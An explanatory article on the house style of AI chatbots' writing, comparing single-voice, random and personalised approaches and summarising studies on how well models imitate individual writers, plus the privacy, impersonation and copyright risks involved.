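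Developers may also mistake the house style for quality. When Rosmine asked a small GPT-5.4 model to compare human web texts with models' versions of them, it preferred GPT-5.4's version to the human text 98% of the time and Claude 4.6's version 94% of the time. Rosmine warns that model judges are known to favour text by models, especially their own. A company that relies on such judges could remove its model's tics, see the quality score fall, and conclude that the training had made the writing worse.

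## Should a model have one voice, or a different one for each user?

A company whose model can write in several styles has to decide how to choose among them. The model could vary its wording at random, so that even one user's answers would differ in style. It could adapt to each user and keep to that user's style, so that text would vary from user to user. Or the company could give its model a single voice, and variety would come from the differences between companies' models.

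Suppose thank-you notes have five equally good openings, and a fifth of people habitually use each one. The table shows the chance that two notes open the same way.

| Who or what picks the opening | Two notes from one person | Two notes from different people |
|---|---|---|
| One model with one favourite | 100% | 100% |
| One model that picks at random | 20% | 20% |
| One model that follows each user's habit | 100% | 20% |
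| Five equally popular models, each with its own favourite | 100% | 20% |
| The same five models, if one has 60% of users and the others 10% each | 100% | 40% |

Random variation and personalisation make different people's notes equally varied, but only personalisation lets the reader still learn something about the sender from the opening. Random variation is better for someone who reads a lot of one chatbot's prose, because that person sees all five openings instead of one. Relying on several models for variety works only if people use different ones.

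The best choice therefore depends on whether people will read the text as the chatbot's or as the user's own.

### What developers offer

OpenAI gives ChatGPT one default voice and lets users adjust it. The default comes from the Model Spec, OpenAI's formal framework for how its models behave (*Inside our approach to the Model Spec*, 2026). According to OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, the February 2025 version made the default "warm, empathetic, and helpful" and gave separate guidance on formatting, such as when to use bullet points.

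Users who want something else can choose from six presets, which OpenAI calls personalities: Professional, Friendly, Candid, Quirky, Efficient and Cynical. Nerdy, the source of the goblins, is no longer on the list. OpenAI's *Characteristics in ChatGPT* describes four further controls, for warmth, enthusiasm, emojis, and headers and lists, each with the settings More, Default and Less. The six presets and the default voice, combined with these settings, give 567 combinations (7 × 3⁴).

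The presets change the tone more than the house style. OpenAI publishes sample replies from the presets, and some are strikingly alike. When a user has a big presentation coming up, the Quirky reply includes "you're not there to impress them—you're there to inform them", and the Candid reply includes "your job isn't to impress them, it's to help them". Both make nearly the same point with the best-known tic, the "not X but Y" contrast. When a user worries about an unanswered message, four of the seven replies include the idea that brains fill in silences or blanks. A few samples can't show how often this happens, but OpenAI chose these to show how the presets differ.

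ChatGPT also doesn't necessarily use the preset when a user asks for an email, a social media post or a résumé. It matches the instructions and the context, which is sensible, since a sarcastic tone would rarely suit a job application. But presets therefore do little to vary the text that people send under their own names, and experiments have found that models make this kind of text more alike.

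For that kind of text, OpenAI offers custom instructions and memory. *Personalizing ChatGPT* (2026) explains that custom instructions tell ChatGPT what to know about a user and how to respond. OpenAI's training materials suggest asking ChatGPT to write sales emails "in your personal tone" or giving it samples of a brand's style to copy.

OpenAI also used custom instructions to deal with ChatGPT's em dashes. Digital Trends' *ChatGPT finally fixes the em dash habit because punctuation matters* quotes Sam Altman's announcement in November 2025 that ChatGPT would avoid em dashes if users asked it to in their custom instructions. Gizmodo's *ChatGPT achieves a new level of intelligence* points out that this did not fix the model's general output, and that some users who replied to Altman were still getting em dashes. A fix like this helps only people who dislike the tic enough to look for the setting.

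OpenAI has made at least one small change that adds variety for everybody. According to its *ChatGPT release notes* (2026), ChatGPT's voice mode has since October used a wider range of short phrases to tell people it is searching.

Wang, Tripto and colleagues (2025) note in *Catch Me If You Can?* that Anthropic's Claude already had settings for tone, voice and formality in May 2025. They argue that a few such settings can rarely capture a personal style.

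### Imitating a writer from a few samples

Showing a model some of the user's own writing seems more promising. Wang and colleagues tested this with texts by 400 ordinary people. They gave each of six models five texts by one person and a summary of another text by the same person, and asked it to write the summarised text in that person's style. They then used programs trained to recognise authorship to test whether the model's version and the original appeared to be by the same person. The table shows how often GPT-4o's versions passed.

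| Kind of text | With no samples | With five samples |
|---|---|---|
| News articles | 93% | 95% |
| Emails | 85% | 96% |
| Forum posts | 57% | 64% |
| Blog posts | 8% | 19% |

The high score for news is weak evidence of imitation, because nearly as many versions passed when the model had never seen the journalist's writing. The programs were probably responding to the subject and genre. On blogs, which are a harder test, the samples helped, but the model still usually failed.

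Increasing the number of samples from two to ten made little difference. Choosing samples on the same subject as the new text made the imitations worse, perhaps because those samples showed less of the writer's range. The detector GPTZero still classified only 17% of GPT-4o's emails, and less than 1% of its other texts, as human-written.

Newer models have the same problem. In *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?*, Gupta and Ishihara (2026) chose 100 Amazon reviewers whose styles were especially consistent. They gave each model three reviews by one person, about 2,100 words in all, and asked it to imitate that person in a review of a different kind of product. They judged the results with the kind of authorship embeddings that Baumler and colleagues used. An imitation counted as a success if its distance from the samples was below the cut-off that best separates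 pairs of texts by the same person from pairs by different people.

| Model | Successful imitations |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 32.5% |
| Claude Opus | 2.5% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 1.5% |
| GPT 5.2, GPT 5.2 Pro and DeepSeek 3.2 | 0% |

Gemini did best largely by copying. With a simple prompt, its 200 reviews produced 743 exact matches with sentences in the samples, or nearly four per review. When Gupta and Ishihara split each person's six real reviews into two sets and compared them, they found only 58 exact matches across all 100 people. A longer prompt that forbade copying only reduced Gemini's total to 690.

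The other five models' imitations were, on average, 0.38 to 0.49 away from the samples. Two reviews by different people were 0.37 apart on average, so a random stranger's review would have matched the samples about as well, or better. The comparison is rough because the figure for strangers comes from a larger pool of reviewers.

The models' own styles were also still detectable when each model imitated 100 different people. A classifier judging whether a person or one of the six models had written a review was right 87% of the time. The strongest clue for Grok was the word "Compared". Switching models would therefore change the style, but most of the models' reviews were still clearly distinct from the human ones.

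People with a consistent style were easier to imitate for five of the six models. Having an unusual style made no reliable difference. Personalisation from samples may therefore work worst for people whose writing varies most between texts.

### Training on one author's books

Retraining a model on one person's writing works much better. *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025) compared both methods with the work of 28 writers from leading American creative writing programmes. The writers and the models wrote passages of up to 450 words in the style of celebrated authors such as Han Kang and Salman Rushdie. They all received the same 20 excerpts, a description of the author's style and a detailed account of what the passage should contain.

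The researchers also made a separate version of GPT-4o for each of 30 living authors. They bought each author's complete works, cut them into passages of 250 to 650 words, and had GPT-4o describe what happened in each passage. They then used supervised fine-tuning to teach each version to turn the descriptions back into the author's passages.

The 28 writers and 516 other readers with college degrees compared human and AI passages without knowing which was which. The table shows how often they chose the AI passage. The figures for prompted models are calculated from the paper's odds ratios.

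| Readers and question | Prompted models | Fine-tuned GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Writers: which is closer to the author's style? | 29% | 74% |
| Writers: which is better written? | 27% | 58% |
| Other readers: which is closer to the author's style? | 51% | 80% |
| Other readers: which is better written? | 57% | 70% |

Fine-tuning also seems to have removed much of the house style. The detector Pangram flagged 97% of the prompted passages as AI-written and only 3% of the fine-tuned ones. Before fine-tuning, the writers tended to reject passages the detector rated as likely AI-written. Clichés accounted for about 16% of that tendency before fine-tuning and almost none of it afterwards.

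This is the strongest evidence that a model can take on an individual voice, but it rests on just 30 passages from fine-tuned models, one per author. The human writers were also imitating someone else's style, so the result doesn't show that readers would prefer the model to Rushdie. The prompted passages came from three models and covered 50 authors, so training isn't the only difference between the two columns.

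It also doesn't show what fine-tuning could do for an ordinary user. The amount an author had written made no difference to the result, but even the least prolific author had published whole books. Training the model and generating 100,000 words cost a median of $81 per author, so cost is less of an obstacle than it might seem. But Wang and colleagues consider a separate model for every user impractical, and most users have only a few writing samples.

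### Learning from a user's edits

A system can also learn from the changes people make to its drafts. One person interviewed for *PersonaMail* (2026), by Yao, Yang and colleagues, always replaced the opening "I hope this message finds you well" and wished the software would remember. When a user changes a draft, the paper's email tool, also called PersonaMail, stores the old wording, the new wording and the user's reason, and it can apply the same change to later emails with one click. Before writing, it also asks about the recipient, for example how well the two people know each other and who has more power, and it can save the answers for similar recipients.

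Sixteen people wrote difficult emails, such as one refusing a friend a favour. Each wrote one email with Google's Gemini and Gmail, then three with PersonaMail, which used the same Gemini model.

| Measure | Gemini and Gmail | PersonaMail |
|---|---|---|
| Rating of the first draft, out of 7 | 4.31 | 5.81 |
| Rating after revision, out of 7 | 6.12 | 6.94 |
| Time for the first email | 15 min 24 s | about 18 min |
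| Average time for later emails | not tested | 8 min 55 s |

The participants rated their own emails and always used PersonaMail second, so practice and novelty may explain part of the improvement. The later emails also had related themes, which made saved settings unusually useful. Much of the gain in the first draft probably came from the questions about the recipient, since the tool had no information about the user yet.

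Yao and colleagues didn't test whether the emails sounded like their senders, or whether different people's emails became less alike. The tool suggests answers to its questions and alternative phrasings, so many users could end up choosing the same ones. Still, it lets users correct the model, which shows exactly which of the model's habits they dislike, whereas the model would have to guess this from five old emails.

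### What variety costs

A consistent voice helps people interpret a model's answers. Suppose a chatbot says on Monday that a plan will "probably" work, and on Tuesday that it "may well" work. If its wording varies at random, the user can't tell whether it has become less confident. Giving each user a different voice that stays the same over time avoids this problem, but two users who compare answers may mistake a difference in tone for a difference in advice.

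The advice may also change with the personality. In OpenAI's sample replies to someone who asks whether they could teach a raccoon to use a tennis racket, ChatGPT's Cynical personality answers "yes, technically" and its Candid personality answers "not really". OpenAI says that a personality doesn't affect what ChatGPT can do or which safety rules it follows, but the same difference could matter in an answer about a rash.

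Personalisation also needs personal data. PersonaMail's records show whom a user fears or wants to impress, and how they handle those people. Yao and colleagues call this a "social graph of vulnerability" and warn that a criminal could use it to design a convincing fraud. They recommend encryption and letting users inspect and delete what the system has stored. According to OpenAI, temporary chats in ChatGPT ignore memory and custom instructions by default. Someone who uses one to avoid being remembered therefore also loses any style they had set up through those features.

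A model that can write in a user's voice can also help others impersonate that user. Gupta and Ishihara describe a fraudster who writes to an employee in the style of their manager. Gemini's copying could help here, since a message may be more convincing if it contains the manager's real phrases. The other models' low success rates are only partly reassuring, because they come from simple prompts. Gupta and Ishihara cite earlier work in which more elaborate attacks with open models fooled authorship-checking programs up to 78% of the time.

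For professional authors, the threat is competition. The writers in the study by Chakrabarty and colleagues would have charged about $25,000 for 100,000 words, compared with $81 for the fine-tuned model, though the $81 doesn't include the work of turning raw passages into a book. American copyright law protects an author's words but not their style. Chakrabarty and colleagues suggest that companies could instead make models refuse to imitate individual authors. That could work when a request names Margaret Atwood, but it would do little to protect a private person, because a model can't tell whether the emails someone pastes in are their own.

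ChatGPT's habit of repeating its users' nouns may already limit the words language learners see, and drafts in a learner's own style would limit the constructions too. If someone begins every request with "I want to ask you", a well-personalised assistant will do the same, and the learner may never meet "I was wondering whether". Yao and colleagues raise a similar worry that PersonaMail could save a user's habit of apologising too much to senior colleagues and make it easier to repeat. They suggest that the system should sometimes ask users whether they still want a pattern it has learned. They didn't study language learners, but this would suit learners too. A language tutor could go further by drafting the email in the learner's own style, then showing two or three other ways to make the same request and explaining when people use each one.
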